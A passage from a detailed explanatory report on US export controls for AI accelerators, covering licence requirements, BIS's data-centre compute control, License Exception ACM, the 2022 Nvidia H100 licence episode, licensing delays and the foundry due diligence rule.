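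The five-country requirement does not apply, and no licence is needed, when the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as the shipper files a monthly report under the new section 743.10. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the control-list paragraph, product name and stock number, TPP, quantity and date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so the report for a server shipped on Thursday 31 December 2026 is due on Monday 4 January 2027. In practice, firms need to collect parent-company details before the goods leave, because those that start at the end of the month will miss the deadline.

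The wording leaves at least one case unclear. Suppose a Thai company owns a data centre, buys the servers and rents all of them to an American tenant. The tenant looks like an end user headquartered in the US, but the company receiving the servers is Thai. I would not ship on the basis of the tenant's US headquarters without written advice from BIS.

The US moved the United Arab Emirates out of D:4 and into A:5 in July 2026, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes. The move improved the country's standing, but according to Baker McKenzie, AI chips still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

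### Who receives it, and where is the ultimate parent?

Any AI chip sent anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if it is for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count relayed by The Vanguard USA. The headquarters test dates from 17 November 2023.

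In January 2025 BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for ".a" items from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS then stopped enforcing that requirement, some exporters asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that it had not, because the non-enforcement policy applied only to items that were not for companies subject to the test. The guidance also said that, "until further notice", bona fide data-centre operators need not stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing equipment they already have.

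In November BIS explained how it reads the words "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, it considers a shipment to be for a Chinese company if that company buys it directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing capacity. BIS maintains that the test has always meant this and advises firms that broke it to file a voluntary self-disclosure.

BIS's reading is easy to accept for purchasers. If a Chinese company pays for chips through an agent in Singapore, the chips are for the Chinese company in the ordinary sense. The reading is much weaker for remote users, as an account of the law before November 2026. WilmerHale quote earlier BIS advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. They add that BIS had pushed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act,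 apparently believing it needed the extra power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that operators meanwhile built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and rented computing power from them to Chinese customers who could not buy the chips. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about those earlier deployments contestable. A firm that supplied such a data centre should take legal advice before deciding whether to disclose this. For new shipments, BIS's reading is the one to follow, even if it misdescribes the earlier law.

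The recipient check applies to more than AI chips because exporters need a licence to supply companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List, in most cases with any item subject to the EAR. A substrate or power supply that 3A090 does not cover can still need a licence if the buyer is on the list.

BIS has twice postponed extending its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Its affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, covers any company that listed entities own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds up the holdings of several listed owners, so it would cover a plant in which one listed company holds 30% and another 25% (BIS 2025). BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Cassidy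 Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) attributes the new date to the trade truce between the United States and China, the Busan Agreement, which the two countries extended in September until the same day.

Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically restricted, though existing due diligence duties still apply. If the suspension ends, the change will matter least for accelerators, because the headquarters test already covers most Chinese-owned buyers. It will matter more for the test equipment, drawings and ordinary components that a chip programme sends to part-owned suppliers. BIS has written the rule and could let it take effect with little warning, so it makes sense to record listed companies' stakes in suppliers on the supplier map now.

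### What will it be used for?

The largest new control in the November rule, section 744.24, covers access to computing power rather than ownership of chips. A firm needs a licence to send AI chips, boards, servers or the related software and technology to a data centre in any country if it has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing access to or for certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau or a D:5 country. The control does not cover HBM on its own. BIS reviews applications case by case.

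The limit applies to the capacity those customers can use, not to the data centre's total size. With eight H100s per server, 94 servers stay under the limit and 95 exceed it. Sites that pool their resources over a network count together, so splitting a cluster between two buildings doesn't avoid the limit. Some summaries of the rule describe access for "a company" and others for several companies, so a careful operator would add up the capacity available to all its Chinese and other D:5 customers.

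This control and the headquarters test catch different data centres:

- A centre has 400 H100s and rents 250 to a Chinese company. That is about 4 million TPP, far below the limit, but it is more than half the capacity, so on BIS's reading the chips are for the Chinese company.
- A centre has 20,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to the same company. That is only 5% of capacity, but it comes to 15.8 million TPP, so section 744.24 applies.

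"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and the new rule makes the exporter responsible for finding out. The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, and keep records. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information. If the shipment didn't need a licence, the exporter must also tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS authorization.

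BIS also counts indirect access, which it interprets broadly. According to Holland & Knight, the control applies where a customer from another country trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in the training, or provides models to it. A Singaporean AI developer that trains on rented chips and sells the finished model to a bank in Beijing could bring the data centre it uses within the rule. An exporter three steps away from the bank would struggle to discover the sale.

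The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, but only if the customer uses the computing access for nothing else and the operator files with BIS. Centres that were already serving D:5 customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't could face "future export restrictions" under the rule. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

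A chip development programme will rarely come near 12 million TPP, since few test laboratories have hundreds of accelerators. It is more likely to fall under the older use controls in section 744.23, which cover supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China and can require a licence even for equipment that isn't on the AI list. The November rule also added a foundry control to that section, under which some advanced chips need a licence for every destination unless their designer has BIS's approved or authorized status.

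### Does an exception apply?

Most licence exceptions in the EAR cannot be used for AI chips. Section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) lists the ones that may be, so a firm has to check that an exception is listed there before reading its terms. The list includes License Exception ACM and the exception for replacement parts in section 740.10. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) notes that the replacement parts exception excludes Country Group E:1, the countries that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism.

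Licence exception ACM and several others remain available in some circumstances for the five newly controlled countries. No exceptions are available for the data-centre control unless BIS provides otherwise. The monthly reporting route for American companies removes only the five-country licence requirement and isn't a licence exception. An American cloud company in Thailand that gives a Chinese customer 1,000 H100s therefore still needs a licence for its next delivery.

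Whether or not a shipment needs a licence, the firm should record the facts behind that decision and keep the record for five years, the EAR's retention period. The parent company may have changed hands by the time BIS asks about the shipment.

### Four shipments

The table assumes that the chip's designer has approved or authorized status, that nobody in the transaction is on the Entity List, and that the sample is an unreleased accelerator with about the H100's performance. The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced for China in January 2026 only covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The sample is under that limit but isn't yet on sale in the United States, so a licence application for it would probably face a presumption of denial.

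| Question | Die from TSMC in Taiwan to Amkor's packaging plant in South Korea | Sample from California to a laboratory in Shanghai | Server with eight H100s from Taiwan to a data centre in Thailand | Faulty H100 module from Texas to a repair centre in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the item covered? | Yes, 3A090.a | Yes, 3A090.a | Yes, 4A090 | Yes, 4A090 |
| Does US law reach it? | Yes, foreign direct product rule | Yes, it is in the United States | Yes, foreign direct product rule | Yes, it is in the United States |
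| Does the destination trigger a requirement? | No | Yes, even if the laboratory is American-owned | Yes, unless the recipient is American and the shipper reports | No |
| Does the recipient or its parent? | No, Amkor is American | Yes, if the parent is Chinese | Only if the operator or main remote user is from Macau or a D:5 country | Only if the repairer's parent is |
| Does the use? | No, given the designer's status | Not for ordinary testing | Yes, if D:5 and Macau customers get more than 12 million TPP | No |
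| Does an exception apply? | None needed | None that fits | None for an ordinary sale | None needed |
| Result | No licence | Licence, probably refused | Licence for a Thai operator; monthly report for an American one without such customers | No licence, but the firm must check the replacement's return trip separately if it goes anywhere but the United States |

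## Getting samples to partners during development

If BIS refuses a licence to sell a finished chip, the seller loses a customer, but refusing one for an engineering sample can delay the product for customers in every country. Without the sample, the companies waiting to build boards, cooling and software around the chip may have to stop work. The harm depends on which partner goes without the sample and at what point in development.

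### From first silicon to volume production

Several months after tape-out, the designer receives the first chips of a new design, called first silicon. Engineers mount one on a test board, switch on its power supplies in order, check that its clocks run and load a short program. They then start up more of the chip until it can run ordinary software, a process called bring-up. High-bandwidth memory is an early difficulty because the chip has to adjust the timing of thousands of data connections before it can read anything reliably.

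Bring-up normally takes place in the designer's own laboratories, so it needs few licences if those are in the United States or another unrestricted country. Staffing may still require a licence, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as an export. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) warned investors that new limits on these "deemed exports" were likely and could keep the company's research teams from meeting their schedules.

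Next, engineers run many chips across a range of voltages, temperatures and clock speeds to find out where they fail. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, can work around some faults. Others need a new version of the silicon, which engineers call a stepping. Changing only the wiring layers is quicker, because the foundry can hold back part-finished wafers and complete them with new masks. Changing the transistors means starting again from bare wafers. Either way, partners receive new samples and repeat some of their tests.

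In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had shipped customer samples of its Blackwell chip in the quarter to July, that it had changed a mask to improve the share of usable chips, and that volume production would begin in the quarter to January 2025. Volume production was therefore planned to start three to nine months after the samples shipped.

Board makers start work while the chip is still being debugged. Nvidia often supplies processors and memory to its contract manufacturers on consignment and still owns them while the manufacturer builds and tests boards to Nvidia's specifications. The manufacturer needs real chips because an accelerator's power draw can jump within microseconds, and simulations don't capture every effect on the board. Server makers use the boards to finish their cooling and firmware.

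The chip also has to pass reliability tests. JESD47, a widely used standard from the industry body JEDEC, normally requires 77 chips from each of three production lots to run hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without a failure. Buying more test equipment doesn't shorten that time. If 1% of chips were going to fail, all 231 would survive only about 10% of the time (0.99^231 ≈ 0.10), so a clean result gives about 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

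Finally, server makers and large customers qualify complete machines. A server maker that tests three machines with eight accelerators each needs 24 chips, so ten such server makers need 240, not counting spares.

Chip companies rarely publish how many samples they send out. Except for the reliability test figures, the numbers in this table are planning assumptions for a large accelerator.

| Stage | Who needs working chips | How many | For how long |
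|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up | The designer's laboratories | Tens | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Debugging | The designer, packaging companies, memory makers | Hundreds | 2 to 4 months per stepping |
| Board and cooling design | Contract manufacturers, power and cooling suppliers | Tens to hundreds | 3 to 6 months |
| Firmware | Server makers and their software suppliers | Tens to hundreds | Until launch, often longer |
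| Reliability tests | The designer or a test house | 231 for the 1,000-hour test, more for others | 6 weeks or more |
| Server qualification | Server makers, large customers | Hundreds | 2 to 4 months |

The stages overlap, so their durations don't add up to the length of the programme. The designer sends out most samples during the middle and later stages, when a new licence requirement is most disruptive.

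Under the current rules, a designer can usually send samples to a partner in Taiwan or South Korea without a licence. Sending them to a Taiwanese company's plant in Thailand generally requires one, unless License Exception ACM covers the work. Where the destination triggers the requirement, even a single chip needs a licence.

A designer can reduce the number of working chips it has to send to partners. Cooling suppliers can do much of their work with a thermal test vehicle, a dummy package of the right size with heaters in place of the processor. The dummy performs no calculations, so it has no total processing performance (TPP), though its drawings may still contain controlled technology. Partners' engineers can also travel to where a working sample is kept or use it over a network.

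Remote use is riskier when the partner is Chinese, because BIS treats a data centre's chips as intended for the centre's main remote user. A laboratory bench may not count as a data centre, but a designer that reserves a rack of samples for one Chinese partner should ask BIS first.

### Six days in 2022

Nvidia presented the H100 at its developer conference in March 2022. Nvidia's *2022 annual report* (2022) announced that the chip "has arrived", but the company was still developing products around it that summer.

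On Friday 26 August, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the H100 and the older A100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The requirement also covered the A100X, systems containing the A100 or H100, any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, and technology to support or develop these products. The government said it wanted to reduce the risk of military use, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, which WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes. TechTarget's *Nvidia now needs special license to export AI chips to China* reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, was subject to a similar requirement.

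Nvidia made that filing on 31 August. It warned that the requirement might affect its ability to "complete its development of H100 in a timely manner" or to support existing A100 customers, and might force it to move some operations out of China. It said it was seeking exemptions for its "internal development and support activities", and that about $400 million of the quarterly sales it had forecast on 24 August, two days before the notice, might need licences.

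By Thursday morning Nvidia had disclosed that it had received an authorization. Bloomberg Law reported the news at 11:12 UTC, shortly after seven in Washington. According to Nvidia's second filing, the authorization came after its filing of the previous day, so the government had acted within hours of investors learning about the problem. The filings don't show whether the public warning hurried officials along or the two sides were already close to agreement.

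The second filing described three permissions:

| Activity | End date that Nvidia gave |
|---|---|
| Exports, reexports and in-country transfers needed to continue developing the H100 | None |
| Exports needed to support US customers of the A100 | 1 March 2023 |
| A100 and H100 order fulfilment and logistics through Hong Kong | 1 September 2023 |

None of them allowed Nvidia to sell the chips to Chinese customers without a licence.

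Several news reports applied the dates to the wrong activity. TechTarget and Supply Chain Dive wrote that Nvidia could continue H100 development until 1 March 2023. BNN Bloomberg (2022) wrote that Nvidia could carry out the development exports until 1 September 2023, but only through its Hong Kong facility. A planner who relied on these reports would conclude that BIS gives a development team six or twelve months to leave China. But Nvidia gave no end date for development. The authorization isn't public, though, and may have included a limit that Nvidia didn't mention.

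The link to samples is also an inference. Nvidia's filings mention development, support and logistics, but not samples, board makers or repair shops. Tom's Hardware added those, reasoning that Nvidia had many manufacturing partners in China and would need to send them H100s. This is plausible, since a board maker can't finish its work without chips. But Nvidia asked for exemptions for *internal* development, which suggests that the problem at least partly concerned its own engineers in China. Nvidia's 2023 report supports this reading, warning that having to move operations out of China and Hong Kong could hurt research and development as well as distribution.

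A designer with no engineers in China could have ignored Nvidia's problem if it was mainly about Nvidia's own laboratories. But if the problem was board partners, any designer using a Chinese contract manufacturer was exposed. The export rules cover both cases, so a careful firm should check for both.

Five weeks later, in October 2022, BIS extended controls on advanced chips to the whole industry and kept some supply chains through China running with a temporary general licence.

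### Did the H100 ship late?

When Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, it said the chip would be available from the third quarter. On 20 September it announced that the H100 was in full production and that partners would release the first products in October. NVIDIA's 2023 report confirms that shipments began in the financial year that ended on 29 January 2023 but doesn't give a month. Products that arrived in October were on time if Nvidia meant its own third quarter, which ran to 30 October, but up to a month late if it meant the calendar quarter.

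The production schedule also limits how much harm the notice could have done to the chip itself. Fabrication and packaging take several months, so chips that reached customers in October must have entered TSMC's plant before 26 August. Nvidia had therefore probably chosen the stepping it would sell before the notice arrived. The notice could have done more harm to work on boards, firmware and complete servers.

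Nvidia did delay one server, the DGX H100, its own eight-chip machine. It moved the planned release from the third quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023. But the DGX H100 uses an Intel processor that didn't launch until January 2023, after long delays of its own, which is enough to explain the change. On 22 February 2023, Nvidia described its new H100 supercomputer as in full production.

There is no public evidence that the licence requirement delayed the H100, though Nvidia could have lost a few days or used up slack in its schedule without outsiders knowing. Its August warning is weak evidence of an actual delay, because a company has to tell investors about a serious risk even if it expects to avoid it. The effect on sales is easier to see. On its call about the quarter in which the notice arrived, Nvidia said the restrictions had affected its results, according to Platform Aeronaut's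 *NVDA 3Q23 transcript*.

### A simple estimate of the delay

A firm facing a new licence requirement can wait for the licence or move the work to a place that doesn't need one. If it starts on both at once, the work resumes when the first of them succeeds. The delay to the product is then:

delay = min(*L*, *M*) − *S*

*L* is the wait for a licence, *M* is the time needed to move the work, and *S* is the slack, or how long the step can stop before the launch date slips. If the answer is negative, there is no delay.

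Suppose a board maker in China is waiting for samples. A licence to send them would take 10 weeks, moving the work to another board maker would take 16, and the schedule has 4 weeks of slack. The chip firm waits for the licence, and the product is 6 weeks late. If the licence takes 40 weeks instead, the firm moves the work and the product is 12 weeks late. With 16 weeks of slack or more, the launch date doesn't change in either case.

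The formula assumes that the firm starts the move on the first day. Managers often wait, because moving is expensive and the licence may arrive next week. If the firm waits *w* weeks, *M* becomes *w* + *M*. In the 40-week example, a firm that waits 10 weeks before looking for another board maker is 22 weeks late instead of 12.

A refusal makes *L* infinite, so a firm that has been preparing to move is late by *M* − *S*. A firm that waits *w* weeks for the refusal before starting to move is late by *w* + *M* − *S*. BIS would probably refuse a licence for most current samples bound for China, because they are accelerators that aren't yet on sale in the United States. For those samples, the firm should plan to move the work, and apply for a licence only if applying costs little.

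Spare time in the schedule helps only if it is in the step that missing samples would delay. Six spare weeks for software don't help if the missing samples were needed for the power supply. A new stepping, or revision of the chip, can also cause a second delay if the export licence covers only the first version.

### How long BIS takes

BIS must process export license applications within legal time limits. It has nine days for an initial review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It may then refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee of officials takes over. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the clock stops in some cases, such as while BIS waits for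 the applicant to answer a question.

In the 2023 financial year, BIS took 38 days on average, well within that limit, and denied 2% of 37,943 applications, Marine Link reported. BIS approved 85%, so about 13% ended without either decision. Those applicants may have to apply again and wait a second time.

Licensing slowed sharply in 2025. BIS began pausing many licence reviews around 5 February, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), which quotes an industry official with more than two decades' experience who had never "seen them stop like this". The pause lasted for months, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg News investigation carried by Transport Topics. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the bureau's rule-writing and licensing staff had left, and its sources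 said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto almost every licence. A person familiar with BIS disputed that closer control had caused a backlog, and blamed the fall in processed licences partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

Official figures support the companies' complaint about longer waits, but not the largest numbers they give. The average wait rose to 62 days in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which takes the figure from BIS's reports to Congress. A July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) gives the same number.

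The companies' own figures are much higher:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, put the average for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain at 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics.
- In the CSIS survey, which ran from January to March 2026, 56% of firms reported average waits of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for firms that listed China as a main market and 135 for the others.
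- The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, reported in August 2026 that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Most of its respondents said that comparable licences used to take one to three months.

The gap between 62 and 210 days has several causes. The official average covers every kind of export, including firearms and oilfield equipment, and most of those cases are simpler than an advanced chip bound for China. An average of processing times can also include only applications that BIS has finished processing, so a growing backlog barely affects it until BIS clears those cases.

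CSIS had only 31 usable responses, and its 135-day median is based on seven of them. It recruited through industry associations whose members want faster licences, and it acknowledges that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. For an advanced chip, 62 days is an optimistic planning assumption, and 210 is a serious possibility if the application involves China.

The next table applies the formula to these waits, using illustrative values of 28 days of slack and 112 days to move the work. The last three columns give the delay in days.

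| Licence time | *L* in days | Move starts at once | Move starts on day 90 | Nowhere to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 authorization, 2022 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BIS average, 2023 | 38 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| BIS average, 2025 | 62 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Chips to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Legal limit | 90 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CSIS median, firms not focused on China | 135 | 84 | 107 | 107 |
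| CSIS median, China-focused firms | 210 | 84 | 174 | 182 |
| Pending for a year | 365 | 84 | 174 | 337 |

On these assumptions, Nvidia's six-day wait in 2022 would not have delayed the H100, while an average applicant in 2025 would have lost about five weeks. Starting to move the work immediately makes no difference if a licence takes less than 112 days, but it caps the delay if the licence takes longer. During a backlog, the ability to move work therefore matters more than the average licence time.

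### Reducing the wait

The easiest protection is to apply early. A designer knows a chip's TPP before tape-out and can usually name the partners that will receive samples. If it applies at tape-out and the chips take 112 days to come back, the table's 28 days of slack mean BIS can take 140 days without delaying the product. That covers every wait in the table up to the 135-day median. Nvidia couldn't do this in August 2022 because the requirement took effect in the middle of the programme.

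The application should cover the whole programme, including later steppings, spare chips, the technology that goes with the samples, and onward shipments between partners. Nvidia's 2022 authorization, which covered any shipments "needed to continue" development, is a useful model. BIS won't always agree to wording that broad, but a firm that applies only for its first batch will need another licence.

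A firm can't count on emergency processing of its licence application. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, a commentary written after an earlier government shutdown, explains that an emergency application needs a statement of urgency from the end user. The emergency must be a medical or humanitarian need or a possible manufacturing shutdown. Lost revenue isn't enough, so a late prototype would rarely qualify. An emergency licence also expires 30 days after the end of the month in which BIS approves it, which is too soon for most board development.

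Informal pressure may work better, at least for large companies. According to Transport Topics, Kessler told companies that complained about delays to call him. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to find out where their applications stood. CSIS points out that this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage, and a start-up with one chip is least able to absorb a delay.

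### Samples under the 2026 rules

Companies have little reason to announce that a sample is stuck, so the H100 remains the best-documented case. The November 2026 rule could delay other samples. It requires licences for many accelerators going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where server makers have been adding plants, and the published processing times predate the applications it will generate. BIS had planned to add 100 staff by July 2026, according to Transport Topics, but most of its new money was for enforcement and little was for licensing.

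Chip designers in Israel face a problem earlier, before they have samples to send. The November foundry control exempts only designers with approved or authorized status, and Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies can't qualify as authorized. The law firm expects immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't already approved. Such a company may first need a licence to bring its own first silicon home from Taiwan, and until the chips arrive, it can't bring them up or send samples to anyone.

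## Using foreign foundries, packagers and server assemblers

In volume production, every chip passes through a foundry, a packager, a test house and a server plant, often in several countries. If a firm had to apply for a licence at each border, BIS's backlog would limit how fast it could produce chips, so BIS offers standing permissions for manufacturing. Whether a firm can use them depends on where the plant is, who owns it and, since January 2025, who designed the chip.

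### The temporary licence for work in China

The temporary general licence of October 2022, in the EAR's General Order No. 4, let plants in China keep assembling and testing AI hardware for users outside China. It did not allow anyone to sell the chips to Chinese customers.

*Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), a notice for firms that file US export declarations, gives the terms as BIS amended them in December 2024:

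- Firms. The company making the shipment could not have its headquarters in a D:1 or D:5 country or in group E, which covers countries under broad US sanctions. A Taiwanese manufacturer could therefore send accelerators to its own plant in China, but a Chinese manufacturer could not use the licence for its shipments.
- Activities. The licence covered integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution.
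- Places. It covered shipments to China or Macau and transfers within them.
- Items. It covered chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers in 4A090, and the software and technology that go with them.

The general licence did not list development among its activities. Nvidia's private authorization of September 2022 did cover development of the H100, so the general licence was not a full substitute for it. A firm could argue that running a prototype through its checks is testing, but the licence did not mention the design corrections that an engineer in Shanghai might then make.

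The original licence ended on 7 April 2023, and firms had no standing permission for about seven months, until two replacements took effect in November. BIS created them that autumn, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. One covered parts for chipmaking equipment and the other covered advanced computing work, both on behalf of companies with headquarters in less sensitive places.

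The December 2024 amendment added HBM and set different end dates for different items. The licence ran until 31 December 2025 for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and it runs until 31 December 2026 for HBM and some equipment parts.

The temporary general licence for AI chips has probably lapsed. It stops on its end date unless BIS extends it, and National Law Review's list of the permissions that survive the November 2026 rule does not include it. The omission is weak evidence, because BIS could have extended the licence separately, but a firm should still treat it as expired unless it finds a later date in General Order No. 4. If it has expired, a company that wants to mount current accelerators on boards in China needs an individual licence, even if every board will go to the United States.

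### License Exception ACM, clause by clause

License Exception ACM, which BIS created in January 2025, is for plants outside China. Unlike the temporary licence, it has no end date. It is useful in countries where a shipment of AI chips would otherwise need a licence, such as Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. Many packagers and server makers have plants in these countries.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the conditions:

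- The recipient must be a "private sector end user". In its rules on encryption products, BIS uses this term for individuals and commercial firms that no foreign government wholly owns or controls. A state laboratory therefore probably doesn't qualify.
- The recipient must be outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and so must its headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters.
- The ultimate end use must be the "development", "production" or storage of items that are themselves eligible for the exception.
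- The item must be eligible. The list takes in 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers, and related software and technology. A chip in 3A090.a qualifies only if an approved or authorized designer designed it. Chips in 3A090.b and HBM have no such condition.

The exception therefore covers development as well as production and storage. The EAR defines development as all stages before serial production, including assembling and testing prototypes. Production includes manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. A designer can use ACM to send samples and the drawings that explain them to a partner in Malaysia, and later to ship in volume to the same partner.

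| Shipment | Does ACM cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia modules from Taiwan to a Taiwanese-owned server plant in Thailand | Yes | A private company will build them into servers |
| Nvidia samples from California to a Taiwanese board maker's laboratory in Malaysia | Yes | Testing prototypes is development |
| Finished servers to a private warehouse in Singapore | Yes | Storage is a permitted use |
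| Nvidia modules from Taiwan to a Chinese-owned server plant in Thailand | No | The plant's ultimate parent is in a D:5 country |
| Samples from California to an American company's laboratory in Shanghai | No | The laboratory is in a D:5 country |
| Accelerators to run a Thai server plant's own inspection software | No | The plant will compute with them and will not build them into a product |
| Finished servers from the Thai plant to a Thai cloud company | No | The cloud company will run them |

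ACM covers shipping parts to the plant but not shipping the finished server to its user, as the last row shows. The manufacturer has to check that second shipment separately.

Instead of relying on ACM, suppliers to an American-owned plant in one of the five newly controlled countries can file the monthly report that BIS accepts for American recipients. Unlike ACM, this option is available whatever the plant does with the chips. But it is limited to American-owned plants, so a Taiwanese manufacturer with a plant in Penang depends on ACM, which is open to owners from any permitted country.

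A shipper must establish who designed the chip before relying on the exception. The label on the package does not prove this, because a company can put its own name on a chip that another firm designed.

### Why BIS stopped relying on what designers tell foundries

The designer condition comes from the foundry due diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. Until then, a foundry mostly had to rely on its customer's account of what a chip could do. In 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds in 3A090, and that its guidance did not help foundries with those chips.

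A foundry often can't check what a customer says about a chip. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the chip's speed is hard to determine from the file. The customer may also send the dies to another company for packaging, which can combine several modest dies into one powerful product. BIS said it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

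The rule therefore uses facts that manufacturers can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows how much silicon went into the chip.

### Step by step through the foundry rule

The rule applies when a foundry or an OSAT wants to export, reexport or transfer a die or packaged chip. It doesn't apply to servers and other computers that have their own control-list entries, so it affects server assemblers only indirectly.

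1. Is it an advanced logic chip? The rule covers logic chips from a 16/14-nanometre process or anything finer, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. Most modern phone, laptop and network processors are in this class.
2. If so, BIS presumes that the chip is in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The second half of the presumption matters because it blocks the exemption for less powerful gaming chips.
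3. Is the designer approved or authorized? If it is, the presumption falls.
4. If not, did the foundry package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries? If it did, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the transistor count is below the limit.
5. If another company packaged the chip, is that company an approved OSAT? An approved OSAT can make the same attestation.
6. If none of these applies, the foundry or OSAT must treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip, whatever the customer says about it.

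The transistor count is an estimate. For each die from an advanced process:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, even if the designer packed them less tightly. The OSAT adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package, leaving out dies from older processes.

The limit depends on the year in which the shipment is completed and on whether the package contains HBM:

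| Year of shipment | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Probably below 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives the 35 billion limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit for 2029 and later, but does not mention 2028. The natural reading is that the 2027 limit also applies in 2028. A firm with a large order for 2028 should ask BIS to confirm this, because under the stricter reading the limit would return to 30 billion.

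### A small chip and a large one

Suppose a French start-up that is neither approved nor authorized orders a chip for security cameras. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, and Amkor packages it in South Korea. The die measures 100 square millimetres, and 140 million transistors per square millimetre is a reasonable assumption for this process. The package has no HBM.

1. The process is finer than 16/14 nanometres, so BIS presumes that the chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip.
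2. The start-up's status doesn't help.
3. The count is 100 × 140 million, or 14 billion, which is below 30 billion.
4. Amkor is an approved OSAT and attests to the count. The presumption falls, and the start-up classifies the chip by its actual performance.

If the same start-up orders an AI accelerator the size of the H100, with HBM, the formula gives 814 × 140 million transistors, or about 114 billion. Nvidia's published figure for the H100 is 80 billion. Both figures are far above every limit, so no packager can overcome the presumption, and the start-up needs approved or authorized status. If Nvidia had ordered the chip, the presumption would be overcome at step 3, because Nvidia is an approved designer. The chip would still be controlled under 3A090.a, since its TPP is about 15,800.

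The transistor limits are easier to plan around when converted to die sizes. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at 214 square millimetres, 35 billion at 250 and 40 billion at 286. A 240-square-millimetre chip without HBM would exceed the limit in December 2026 but meet it in January 2027. Finer processes have higher transistor densities, so the maximum die size under the same limit is smaller.

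A chip below the transistor limits can still be an advanced AI chip, though BIS considered this "very unlikely". For example, a die of 200 square millimetres with 28 billion transistors would pass. If it performed as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the H100, its TPP would be about 3,900 and its performance density about 19.4, which is well inside 3A090.a. Four of them would match one H100 in raw arithmetic. An attestation overcomes the presumption but doesn't change the chip's classification, so a foundry that knows the true performance must still treat it as controlled, while one that doesn't know could ship it in good faith.

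### Approved and authorized designers

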